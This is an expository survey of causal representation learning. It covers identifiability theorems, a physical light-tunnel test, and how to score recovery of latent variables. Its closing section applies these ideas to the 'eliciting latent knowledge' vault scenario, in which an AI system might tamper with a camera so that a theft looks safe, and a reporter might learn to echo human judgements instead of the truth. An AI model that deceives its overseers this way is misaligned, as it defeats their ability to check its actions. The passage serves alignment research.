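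The rank shows that this folder contains interventions on a root, and the vector $(1,-1)$ shows that the root is $x_1-x_2$ up to scale, which is the level. To find the reading, the learner looks for a second combination that is uncorrelated with the level in the unhooked folder. This rules out any combination $az_1+bz_2$ with $a\neq0$, because it is correlated with the level there.

#### Why each variable needs its own intervention

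In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. If the engineer only pumps, another model can replace the reading with $z_2+cz_1$ for any $c$, because the equation for this combination is the same in both folders.

If she only unhooks the gauge, even the level becomes ambiguous. Let

$$u=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

In the ordinary folder, the level and the reading have variances 1 and 5 and covariance 2. So do $u$ and $v$, since $(5+1-4)/2=1$, $(1+5+4)/2=5$ and $(5-1)/2=2$. In the unhooked folder, each pair consists of independent standard Gaussians. A model that treats $u$ as the water level therefore fits both folders exactly, even though $u$ mixes the level with the reading. Matched pairs would rule out this mixture, as they ruled out the rotated variables of the loose gauge. Without pairs, the learner needs some other difference between the folders.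 For example, if the engineer also shifts the average reading, the mean of $u$ differs between the folders but the mean of the true level doesn't.

### Polynomial mixing and the shape of the data

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* extends the analysis to measurements that are polynomials in the latent variables. It assumes nothing about the causal graph and little about the latent distribution beyond its support having a non-empty interior.

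If the learner's decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, the learned variables must be a linear mixture of the true ones plus a shift. With one latent variable and degree 2, for example, both $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ must equal polynomials of degree at most 2 in $z$. If $\hat z$ contained a $z^2$ term, $\hat z^2$ would contain $z^4$, so $\hat z=az+b$. The theorem requires at least as many measurements as the general polynomial has terms, which is already 286 for ten variables and degree 3.

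An intervention that fixes a variable at one value separates that variable from the rest. Suppose the engineer clamps the needle for a whole folder. The learner looks for a coordinate $\hat z=az_1+ez_2+b$ that is constant throughout the folder. The level $z_1$ still varies there, so $a$ must be 0, and the coordinate is the needle reading $z_2$ up to shift and scale. The learner doesn't need to know which variable the engineer clamped or at what value.

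The theorem also covers folders assembled by selecting ordinary frames in which a variable has the same value. The tank's operator can see the dial, so she could assemble such a folder for it and isolate the evidence without touching the gauge. To do the same for the level, she would have to know when two frames show the same level, which she can't reliably determine from the dial.

#### Rectangles and diagonal bands

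Interventions that let the variable vary can also work, because they may change which combinations of values occur. Suppose the level ranges from 0 to 1 and the gauge is never off by more than 0.1. Plotted by level and reading, ordinary frames occupy a narrow diagonal band. Once the engineer unhooks the needle and lets it stop anywhere, the frames in this folder fill a rectangle. The learner already has the variables up to a linear mixture, so it looks for coordinates in which these frames again fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Mixing level and reading would tilt the rectangle, making the range of one coordinate depend on the value of the other.

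Such an intervention doesn't have to be perfect. Readings near the true level may still be more likely, as long as every reading remains possible at every level. With more than two variables, this argument separates the target only from the variables whose values no longer limit its range. The target may stay mixed with the others. The theorem also assumes bounded ranges, which rules out Gaussian variables. If no variable's range depends on the values of the others in ordinary data, the learner needs no intervention, even when the variables are correlated.

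In the original experiments, simulated polynomial data with one clamped value per variable gave mean correlations of at least 0.95 between learned and true variables. With ten variables and degree 3, the correlations were at least 0.97, although the simulation used 200 measurements instead of 286. Correlations were lower for rendered images of two balls, because a renderer is not a polynomial. They were 0.33 to 0.43 with one clamped value per variable and 0.77 to 0.88 with five, with little further gain after seven. A separate theorem for general smooth mixing guarantees approximate recovery only with many clamped values.

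### Arbitrary smooth mixing with linear Gaussian causes

Buchholz and colleagues drop the polynomial assumption and allow any smooth, invertible mixing function, such as a deep network. They can do so because ratios of densities don't depend on the mixing function. The density of a frame is the density of its latent variables times a factor for how much the mixing function stretches space at that point. The factor is the same in every folder, so it cancels:

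$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_0(x)}=\log\frac{p_i(z)}{p_0(z)}=c_i-\tfrac12\,z^\top\Delta\Theta_i\,z .$$

The second equality holds for Gaussian variables with mean zero. A shift in the mean adds a linear term. For the tank, the two log ratios are

$$\text{pump: }\ \ln2-1.5\,z_1^2,\qquad \text{unhook: }\ 2z_1^2-2z_1z_2 .$$

However the camera distorts the scene, the first function never exceeds $\ln2$, while the second takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. The learner can therefore still tell rank 1 from rank 2, although it can no longer compute a meaningful precision matrix from the pixels. In a rival model, the first function must also equal a constant minus a multiple of the square of that model's root variable. In both models the function reaches its maximum where the square is zero, so the constants agree and the rival's root variable is a multiple of the level.

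The general proof works through the variables in causal order and shows that any two models that fit the data differ by a linear map. The theorem for linear mixing then applies. As with linear mixing, one perfect intervention per variable, with unknown targets, identifies the graph, and the variables up to order and scale.

Buchholz and colleagues also give counterexamples showing that the theorem fails if the noise may have any distribution, or if the interventions set a variable to a constant, although such interventions worked in the polynomial case. The theorem also requires the learner to know which dataset is observational.

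To estimate the log ratio, they trained a network to distinguish the datasets and gave its last layer the quadratic form that the theory predicts. In their 2023 experiments with nonlinear mixing and 5 or 10 latent variables, the learned variables had mean correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On pictures of 2, 5 and 10 balls, the mean correlations were 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89. The learned graph for ten balls had 11 errors on average, compared with 37 for an empty graph.

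In these tests, every intervention also shifted the mean of its target. The theorem doesn't require this, but without shifts training often missed the best solution. When the team copied the earlier linear set-up, which has no shifts, their nonlinear network scored 0.05 and a linear version scored 0.90, although the variables were identifiable from the data in both cases.

### No restriction on the causal equations

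If the gauge responds to the level along an unknown curve, the log ratio between unhooked and ordinary frames is an unknown function of both variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* avoids this difficulty by comparing two different interventions on the same variable. Suppose the engineer unhooks the gauge for two folders and draws readings with variance 1, centred on 0 in the first and on 1 in the second. The level has the same distribution in both, so it cancels along with the mixing function, and the log ratio is

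$$\log\frac{p_{\text{second}}(x)}{p_{\text{first}}(x)}=z_2-\tfrac12 .$$

A classifier that separates the two folders perfectly well would thus compute the reading itself.

The theorem requires two perfect interventions on every latent variable. The learner must know which two datasets share a target, but not which variable the target is. In any model that fits the data, the ratio of the two datasets' probability densities depends on a single latent variable. If this ratio always rises or always falls with that variable, differentiating it with respect to the others shows that each learned variable depends on exactly one true variable. The data then identify the graph, and the variables up to order and invertible rescaling, for any smooth causal equations and any smooth invertible mixing. Observational data are not needed. Two interventions that give the same distribution over some range provide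 no information there, and if this happens to several variables, another model can fit the data while mixing them within that range.

For systems of two variables, ordinary data and one intervention on each variable are enough under an extra condition. This condition excludes a rival model that swaps the targets, attributing the pumped folder to its second variable and the unhooked folder to its first. It uses the ratio of the new density of $z_2$ to its old density given $z_1$. Some continuous function of this ratio must have different averages in the ordinary and pumped folders. In the tank, the logarithm of the ratio is $2z_1^2-2z_1z_2$, which averages $2-4=-2$ over ordinary frames and $0.5-1=-0.5$ over pumped ones, so the condition holds.

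The ratio must also have a non-zero slope in $z_2$ at every state. A linear Gaussian gauge never meets this requirement, because the slope is zero along a line of states whichever Gaussian the engineer draws the new readings from. The experiments still used linear Gaussian equations. In 50 simulated systems, the model with the correct graph and targets usually fitted held-out data best, and only that model reliably recovered the variables.

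#### When nobody knows which folders belong together

In *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) still require two perfect interventions per variable, but they don't need to know which datasets share a target. They also require observational data. They allow the slope to be zero on a set of states with probability zero, so the line in the Gaussian example doesn't violate their assumptions.

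Their method compares scores, where the score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density. For the tank, the differences in score are:

| Folders compared | Level coordinate | Reading coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and pumped | $-3z_1$ | 0 |
| Ordinary and unhooked | $4z_1-2z_2$ | $-2z_1$ |
| Unhooked around 0 and unhooked around 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pumped and unhooked | $7z_1-2z_2$ | $-2z_1$ |

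Compared with ordinary data, an intervention changes the score in the coordinates of its target and the target's direct causes. The scores under two interventions on the same variable differ only in that variable's coordinate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would turn the third row into $(0.71,\,0.71)$, with two non-zero entries instead of one. Varıcı and colleagues prove that no encoder produces fewer non-zero entries than the true one, so the learner can search for the encoder with the fewest. Comparing each intervention with ordinary data then reveals each variable's direct causes, and hence the graph.

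The algorithm tries every matching to find which datasets come from interventions on the same variable. A wrong matching provably violates at least one of the constraints on the pattern of zeros. However, the number of matchings grows quickly, from 120 for five variables to more than 3.6 million for ten. The experiments did not include this search because the algorithm was given the correct matching.

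Those experiments used five or eight variables, a mixing function of known form, and only 100 or 300 samples per graph. Given the exact scores, the algorithm recovered five variables with a relative error of 0.03 to 0.04 and eight variables with an error of 0.16 to 0.24. With scores estimated from the data, the errors rose to between 0.69 and 1.19. Estimating every variable as zero would give an error of 1, so the estimated scores were nearly useless.

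### What soft interventions leave mixed

All the theorems above except the one about ranges rely on perfect interventions. If the engineer only changes the gauge's spring, a model with $z_2+cz_1$ in place of the reading fits the data equally well for any $c$, as it did with matched pairs when she only jolted the gauge. For linear Gaussian causes, Buchholz and colleagues prove that one soft intervention per variable is enough to identify which variables lie upstream of which, but neither the full graph nor the variables themselves.

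Even this requires interventions that change how the variable depends on its causes. If the engineer only makes the gauge's error larger or smaller, she multiplies the row $r$ by a constant, and the change in the precision matrix has rank 1, as it would if the gauge had no causes. When every intervention affects only the noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

#### Surrounding parents

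Nonlinear causal equations allow a stronger result. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, credit Jin and Syrgkanis with proving in 2023 that soft interventions on single variables can identify the whole causal graph, if the learner knows which datasets come from interventions on the same variable. Each recovered variable may still be mixed with its surrounding parents, which are the direct causes it shares with every variable it directly causes.

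In a chain from valve to level to reading, the definition gives:

| Variable | Direct causes | Surrounding parents | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | none | none | the valve |
| Level | valve | none | the level |
| Reading | level | level | a blend of reading and level |

The valve is not a surrounding parent of the level because it doesn't act on the gauge directly. Suppose a rival model replaced the level with level plus $c$ times valve. To predict the reading, it would have to subtract the valve's contribution, so its graph would need an extra arrow from valve to gauge. A learner that selects the graph with the fewest arrows rejects this model. If the valve did shake the gauge directly, the true graph would already contain that arrow and the rival model would not need an extra one. The reading has no effects to provide such a check, so a rival model can always mix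 the level into it. This is still useful to anyone who wants the state, because the level is recovered without the valve or the reading mixed in.

Ng and colleagues reach the same level of recovery with less information about the interventions. The interventions may be soft or perfect and may affect several variables at once, and the result doesn't require knowing which datasets share a target. The last point matters because knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent, they prove, to knowing the targets themselves, up to the variables' names. In a revised version of their paper, they withdraw an earlier claim to identify the variables more precisely than Jin and Syrgkanis do.

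In exchange, they assume additive Gaussian noise, or Gaussian noise whose size depends on the causes. With additive noise, a gauge that follows $z_2=f(z_1)+\varepsilon_2$ contributes the term $-\tfrac12(z_2-f(z_1))^2$ to the log density. Differentiating twice with respect to $z_2$ gives the constant $-1$, so every third derivative that includes $z_2$ twice is zero. This isn't true of the level if the gauge is nonlinear. For $f(z_1)=z_1^2$, the third derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $-12z_1$. The learner can therefore use third derivatives to recognise a variable without effects, which second derivatives don't allow because they show only which variables interact. The learner then identifies that variable's causes, sets it aside and repeats with the rest.

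The folders must also differ in sufficiently varied ways. The theorem requires at least $3n+3e+t-2s+1$ of them, where $n$ is the number of variables, $e$ and $t$ are the numbers of links and triangles in the undirected network of dependences, and $s$ is the number of variables without effects. This comes to 8 folders for the two-variable tank and 14 for the chain of three. The theorem does not cover a gauge that is linear in every folder, because the third derivatives then vanish for the level too. Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulations with three variables, where the blending followed the predicted pattern.

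### Discrete latent variables

The variables so far have been continuous, but many questions about a state have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the tank is more than half full. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, show that variables with finitely many values can be identifiable from data collected without interventions. Their theorem identifies the variables up to order, including the meaning of 0 and 1, whereas the scale of a continuous variable is always arbitrary.

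The theorem replaces the information from interventions with assumptions about the measurements:

- Given the latent variables, the measurements vary independently of each other.
- Each latent variable affects several measurements. With $K$ binary variables there must be at least $2K+1$ measurements in total, arranged so that two separate sets of $K$ measurements can each be matched one to one with the variables that affect them.
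- The measurements affected by one variable never include all those affected by another.
- A measurement is higher when all the latent variables that affect it equal 1 than when any of them equals 0.
- Every combination of latent values occurs, and the distribution is faithful to the graph.

One binary variable could represent whether the tank is more than half full, and another whether the dial shows more than half. Three brightness readings from the glass wall and three from the dial would satisfy the conditions about which measurements each variable affects. A recording of the dial alone would not, because none of its measurements depends directly on the water level. A shadow that darkens several spots at once would violate the independence assumption unless the model included it as another latent variable.

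The two binary variables have four joint states. A theorem about decomposing multi-way probability tables shows that any rival model can only relabel these states, which leaves $4!=24$ possibilities. Zhang and colleagues then recover which variables affect which measurements. A relabelling that respects this pattern can only reorder the variables or swap 0 and 1 within a variable, which leaves 8 possibilities. The assumption about higher measurements rules out swapping 0 and 1, so only the two orderings of the variables remain. The guarantee holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero.

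The learner finds the graph only up to Markov equivalence, so it cannot distinguish graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The direction of the arrow between level and gauge therefore remains unknown, as it did for single frames of the Gaussian tank.

### Assumptions and guarantees compared

In the table, "full" means that the data identify the graph and also identify the variables up to order and invertible rescaling. If the causes are linear Gaussian, the rescaling is linear. Mixing functions labeled "smooth" are also invertible.

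| Result | Mixing | Latent model | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear Gaussian | Ordinary data, one perfect intervention per variable | Full |
| *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* | Polynomial | Any that fills a region | Ordinary data, one clamped value per variable | Variables up to order, shift and scale |
| *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* | Polynomial | Bounded | Ordinary data, interventions that make a variable's range independent of others | Target separated from those others, up to linear mixing |
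| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth | Linear Gaussian | Ordinary data, one perfect intervention per variable | Full |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth | Linear Gaussian | Ordinary data, one soft intervention per variable that changes more than noise | Which variables are upstream of which |
| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | Smooth | Any smooth, two variables | Ordinary data, one perfect intervention per variable, no fine-tuning | Full |
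| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | Smooth | Any smooth | Two perfect interventions per variable, matched | Full |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Smooth | Any smooth | Ordinary data, two perfect interventions per variable, unmatched | Full |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Smooth | Nonlinear | Soft interventions on single variables, matched | Graph, and variables blended with surrounding parents |
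| Ng and colleagues | Smooth | Nonlinear with Gaussian noise | Many varied folders, any mix of interventions | Graph, and variables blended with surrounding parents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each measurement depends on some of the variables | Discrete | Ordinary data only | Variables up to order, graph up to Markov equivalence |

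## A test on a physical device whose hidden variables are known

Most of the experiments so far used data that researchers had generated to suit their own theorem. With real recordings, nobody knows the true hidden variables, so nobody can score the result. In 2025, Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge avoided both problems in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* by testing three published methods on a physical device whose hidden variables they set themselves. None of the three methods consistently recovered those variables.

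### The light tunnel

The device is a long chamber with a lamp at one end. The light passes through two rotating polarising filters before it reaches a camera. A computer sets five inputs, which serve as the latent variables: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the filters. Sensors also record infrared and visible light at three positions, the current the lamp draws, and noisy measurements of the two angles.

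The physics is simple. Pixel brightness rises almost linearly with the LED settings, except where the centre of the image is overexposed. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)+\beta_0,$$

where the small positive constant $\beta_0$ accounts for light that leaks through even when the filters are crossed. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles. To find each angle separately, one has to use the halo that reflections from the filter frames create around the edge of the image. The information is there, since a supervised network trained with the true inputs as labels reliably recovered all five from new images.

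The images also contain noise. The lamp switches on and off 2,000 times a second, the sensors introduce errors, and the filter angles affect the strength of both. The same inputs therefore never produce exactly the same image twice, although most of the theorems assume they do. For comparison, Gamella and colleagues built a simulator without noise, in which a small neural network generates the image and physical formulas give the sensor readings. If a method works on the simulator but not on the device, the cause must be something about the real images.

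The test covers only the step from inputs to observations. The computer drew the inputs from causal models that the researchers chose to fit each method, so the experiment can't show whether such models describe causes in nature. A success would also prove less than a failure, because a method that works on this device might still fail on a more complicated one.

### What the three methods recovered

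The team chose one method from each of three families: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which compares data from different interventions; the multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues; and CITRIS. They used the original code as far as possible, and the developers of the first two methods helped them run it. They also ran preliminary tests on the kinds of synthetic data used in the original papers. The results below are averages over five random initialisations.

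The contrastive method received 10,000 ordinary images and, for each input, another 10,000 taken under an intervention on that input. CITRIS received a sequence of 100,000 observations, most of them for training, and the record of interventions it requires. The contrastive method's main score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each learned variable with a different true one and averages the absolute correlations.

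| Method and score | Real device | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation (1 is best) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph (a reversed arrow counts twice) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: variance in each input explained by its own group of learned variables | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest share of an input's variance explained by a wrong group | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The team scored CITRIS on inputs drawn independently of each other, so correlations between the inputs can't explain the high values in the last row. CITRIS must have assigned information to the wrong group.

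The multi-view method had mixed results. In one test, the first view was the camera image and the second consisted of the lamp's current and the two light sensors in front of the filters. These views share the three colours, and the method recovered them consistently, even though different colour settings can produce similar sensor readings, which violates the theorem's assumption of invertibility. When the second view was an angle sensor, the method should have recovered that angle. The sensor encoder learned to pass on the reading, but the image encoder failed to capture the angle. Results on the simulator were no better.

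### Violated assumptions and failed training

For the contrastive method, the gap between device and simulator points to a violated assumption, and Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. The method relies on the density ratio between interventional and ordinary data being the same for an image $x$ as for its latent variables $z$. With noise, several values of $z$ could have produced the image, and the ratio for the image becomes an average over them:

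$$\frac{p_i(x)}{p_0(x)}=\mathbb E_0\!\left[\frac{p_i(z)}{p_0(z)}\,\middle|\,x\right].$$

The logarithm of this average need not have the quadratic form built into the method's network. But the supervised network could still recover the inputs from the images, so the noise probably hides little about $z$ and should change the ratio only slightly. I therefore find it plausible that, as the team tentatively suggests, noise makes the effects of interventions too hard to detect statistically. The comparison doesn't isolate noise completely, since the simulator also lacks any other detail its network failed to reproduce.

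The other two methods did about as badly on the simulator, so noise can't be the main reason for their failure. In the multi-view test, a supervised network with the same architecture could recover the angles, so the image contained them and the encoder could represent them. This points to a problem in training. The team's after-the-fact guess is that separate colour channels make the colours easy to find, while the angles are less accessible in the image.

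Training CITRIS for twice as long didn't help, nor did using the correct number of latent variables or specifying which ones belonged to which input. The team tested the basic version, not the better one with a separately trained autoencoder, and left out a step for choosing among trained models because it requires the true inputs. They suspect that a combination of violated assumptions and poor optimisation explains the results of both methods, but can't rule out the choice of architecture or a shortage of data.

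### Guarantees for limited data

Identifiability theorems apply to exact distributions. They don't rule out that two very different models have almost the same distribution, and a finite sample may not be enough to tell such models apart.

For example, suppose the loose gauge's level and reading are independent and very slightly non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.01. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 0 for a Gaussian. Because the level and reading are non-Gaussian, linear ICA can identify both. However, the rotated variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ have an excess kurtosis of 0.005, so the analyst has to detect a difference of 0.005 to tell them from the level and reading. An estimate from $n$ frames has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/n}$, which is still 0.01, twice that difference, with 240,000 frames.

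*Beyond identifiability* gives error bounds for a finite number of observations. Its model has $d$ latent variables with linear causal equations and $p$ noiseless measurements, $x=Bz$. In each environment, an intervention holds an unknown group of variables constant. For example, if the engineer clamps the needle, all remaining variation in the measurements comes from the level, which reveals the level's column of $B$. With more variables, the learner finds a variable's column from the direction of variation common to all environments that leave that variable free.

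This works if, for any two variables, some environment clamps the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Four environments are enough for six variables, because each variable can be clamped in a different pair of environments. Ten are enough for 252 variables, and in general the number of environments needs to grow only with the logarithm of $d$. To find the causal graph, the learner also needs ordinary data recorded at two noise levels, and the ratio between the two noise variances must differ from variable to variable.

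If $B$ is sufficiently well conditioned and the covariances are suitably bounded, then with high probability

$$\min_D\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert\hat B-BD\rVert_F\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the sample size, $r$ is the largest number of variables that any environment leaves free, and $D$ allows for the unknown scale of each variable. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. Apart from the logarithm, quadrupling the data halves the bound. An earlier bound for single-variable interventions shrank only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it took sixteen times as much data. The estimated graph is also correct with high probability, provided no causal coefficient is smaller than about $\sqrt{d^2\log(pn)/n}$. Detecting an arrow with a very weak effect may therefore require a lot of data.

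The theorem doesn't apply to the light tunnel, where the mixing is nonlinear and noise adds variation that clamping can't remove. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, allow Gaussian measurement noise but require a known causal graph, known intervention targets and a linear mixing matrix with orthogonal columns. Their method improves each noisy estimate by using the distribution of all the others. If a measurement is $y=\theta+\text{noise}$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of $\theta$ is

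$$\mathbb E[\theta\mid y]=y+\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y),$$

where $f$ is the density of the measurements. For a standard Gaussian $\theta$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, this gives $0.8y$. The algorithm alternates between such corrections and updates of the mixing matrix. On synthetic data and on partly simulated single-cell data, it estimated the latent variables more accurately than the alternatives.

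### When an assumption is only nearly true

More data won't correct a false assumption, and some theorems fail even when the assumption is almost true. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) explains this for polynomial and piecewise linear mixing functions. If we rotate every point (level, reading) of the loose Gaussian gauge by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, the distribution stays the same, but the new coordinates blend level and reading in a nonlinear way. A theorem restricted to polynomials excludes this map, but polynomials can approximate it arbitrarily closely, so the theorem still permits models that fit the data almost perfectly and have almost the same blended variables.

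Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrated the problem with data generated by a piecewise linear approximation of such a map. They started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, but training moved it to a simple rotation of the data, although in theory the mixing function was identifiable up to a linear map.

They also prove a positive result for mixing functions that nearly preserve small distances and angles. Let $\Theta_p(f)$ measure how far the derivative of the mixing function $f$, and that of its inverse, are from a rotation, averaged over all states with an exponent $p$. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian and some regularity conditions hold, one can construct estimates $\hat z$ from the observations with

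$$\mathrm{MCC}(\hat z,z)\ge 1-C\,\Theta_p(f)^2$$

for small enough $\Theta_p(f)$, where MCC is the mean correlation coefficient. Halving the distortion therefore reduces the guaranteed maximum loss to a quarter.

The proof selects the representation with the least distortion among all those that fit the data. A result from the mathematics of elastic materials then shows that a map close to some rotation at every point is close to a single rotation everywhere, up to a shift. The remaining problem is almost linear, and the two researchers show that linear ICA tolerates small nonlinear disturbances.

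This optimisation is difficult in practice, and the result assumes that the distribution of observations is known exactly. The independence assumption also rules out the light tunnel's causally related inputs. The tunnel doesn't preserve distances well, because when the filters are nearly parallel, the cosine term is almost flat and turning a filter hardly changes the brightness. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) extends the study of approximate recovery to cases where structural assumptions are violated, with tests on synthetic data.

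### Scoring recovery when the truth is partly known

Outside a device like the tunnel, an analyst may know only some of the true variables, and only for some observations. The tank's engineer might have a record of the dial and a few hundred dipstick measurements of the level, but no record of anything else that affects the frames.

Correlating the learned variables with such measurements is a poor test of a model when the true variables are causally related. Suppose the level $z_1$ and the reading $z_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, and a model learns $2z_1+z_2$ and $z_1+2z_2$. The mean correlation coefficient is 0.98, even though each learned variable mixes the two.

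Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose treating learned variables as measuring instruments. A measurement model specifies which true variables each instrument should respond to. For every learned variable $\hat z_j$ and true variable $z_i$, a statistical test then checks whether

$$\hat z_j\;\perp\;z_i\;\mid\;\text{all other true variables},$$

meaning that $\hat z_j$ is independent of $z_i$ once the others are fixed. Their score, T-MEX, counts the tests whose results disagree with the measurement model, so 0 is best. As a variable for the level, the blend $2z_1+z_2$ fails, because it still varies with the reading when the level is fixed.

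In a simulation with three latent variables, the team compared three models, each with one learned variable that was supposed to measure only $z_1$. The last three columns give the share of variance in each true variable that the learned variable explained.

| Model | T-MEX | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
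| Deliberately blended with $z_2$ and $z_3$ | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Only the blended model had $z_2$ and $z_3$ mixed in, yet it predicted them less well than the well-trained model did. An analyst who judged by explained variance could therefore have thought the blended model was purer. T-MEX also tracked the error each model caused in estimating a treatment effect.

The team then used real videos of ants to estimate how a randomly assigned treatment affects grooming. A learned variable for grooming should depend on the treatment only through grooming itself, so it should be independent of the treatment among videos with the same true behaviour. The team trained 2,400 models and examined those that classified grooming with over 80 per cent accuracy. Of these, the models that passed this independence test gave less biased estimates of the treatment effect on average ($p=0.0047$). This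 is evidence from real data that the score is useful, but the models learned from labelled examples of grooming, so it doesn't show that a method can discover the variable without labels.

The test needs true values of the variables involved, matched to the model's outputs. It can't detect blending with a variable that nobody measured, and it can miss blending with a measured one if the labelled sample is uninformative. For example, if the gauge never stuck on the days when the engineer used the dipstick, the level and the reading were almost the same throughout, and even a variable that copies the dial could appear to pass one of the tests.

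### Replies and later tests

After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, the tunnel team revised their paper to clarify that different inputs produce different images, and to correct a statement about explained variance. Yao and colleagues cite the tunnel study when they warn against using explained variance to judge identifiability. Their warning weakens the evidence that the multi-view method succeeded with the colours, because a high score doesn't prove that the learned variables exclude the angles. The evidence that the method failed with the angles is unaffected, because an encoder that had captured them would have scored high.

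Other researchers have used the tunnel's data for a task that doesn't require recovering latent variables. *CIDER-FM* (2026) describes a model that predicts a light sensor's reading from the three colour settings while the filter angles remain hidden. The simulator helped select which experiments to give the model before it was evaluated on real measurements, which shows that the simulator can guide work on the real device.

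Several 2026 papers report successful recovery from images that a computer had generated:

- *TRACE* (2026) used rendered images of a cart balancing a pole, under five versions of the dynamics. The mean correlation was 0.970 for the cart's position and the pole's angle.
- Zhang and colleagues constructed images of balls on a seesaw, and their method recovered the causal graph of the four binary latent variables exactly.
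- *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) used image pairs whose related factors matched only up to noise, a weaker requirement than exact agreement. The method recovered most of these factors up to a linear map and a shift, though results depended on how the researchers estimated entropy.
- Acartürk and colleagues went beyond their own theorem by using video of a simulated robot, with dependent samples and an unknown number of latent variables. The learned block still retained substantial information about the robot's pose.

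More realistic simulations have been harder. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of detailed simulated scenes with known causes. Researchers can choose whether its data meet a method's assumptions. On its scenes of falling objects, four earlier methods had mean correlations of only 0.13 to 0.44, according to *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026). The same paper tested whether a learned representation could predict a simulated robot's response to new control disturbances. The representation correctly predicted the direction and much of the longer-term course of the response, but underestimated the immediate effect.

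Researchers rely on simulation largely because true latent variables are hard to obtain for real data, which is the reason Li and colleagues give for using CausalVerse. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) studies real cells, but it too checks the recovery of latent variables on simulated data, the rendered objects of Causal3DIdent.

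## Separating the state of a vault from what its camera shows

Every hidden variable in the light tunnel affected the image, but the methods still failed to recover some of them. A camera can also fail to record the most important variable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators, while the owner watches the room through a camera.

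The system's core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure chooses actions that this model scores highly. Some actions may be too complicated for a person to follow. If one of them swaps the diamond for a fake, or plays a video of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted footage looks as good as it would if the diamond were safe.

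The predictor can't get such footage right without somehow representing the trick. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can write reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters fit those answers equally well. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would conclude. The two give different answers only when a trick would fool a person. If the people writing the answers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

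Could pairs of observations identify the variable that a direct translator needs? None of the theorems so far is about a vault, so "(inference)" marks each conclusion about the vault that goes beyond the cited papers.

### A causal model with three variables

Let $S$ be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone. Let $E$ be 1 if the camera picture shows a diamond and 0 if it shows an empty pedestal. The third variable, $T$, is tampering, with three possible values: none, a film of the diamond, or a film of the empty pedestal. Then

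$$E=\begin{cases}S & \text{if } T=\text{none}\\ 1 & \text{if } T=\text{diamond film}\\ 0 & \text{if } T=\text{empty film}\end{cases}$$

and the graph is $S\to E\leftarrow T$. The state is $S$ and the evidence is $E$. A person who can't detect the tampering will answer from $E$, and so will a human simulator.

Every event in the table starts from an ordinary day, with the diamond in place and no tampering.

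| Event | $S$ | $T$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open theft | 1 → 0 | none | 1 → 0 |
| Hidden theft | 1 → 0 | none → diamond film | 1 → 1 |
| Tampering, diamond untouched | 1 → 1 | none → diamond film | 1 → 1 |
| Tampering, diamond untouched | 1 → 1 | none → empty film | 1 → 0 |

In ordinary footage, a thief who both steals and tampers would be a hidden common cause of $S$ and $T$, which the theorems don't allow. In before-and-after pairs, the thief's act is the intervention, so the thief doesn't have to be a variable in the model.

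### A learner with only the camera picture

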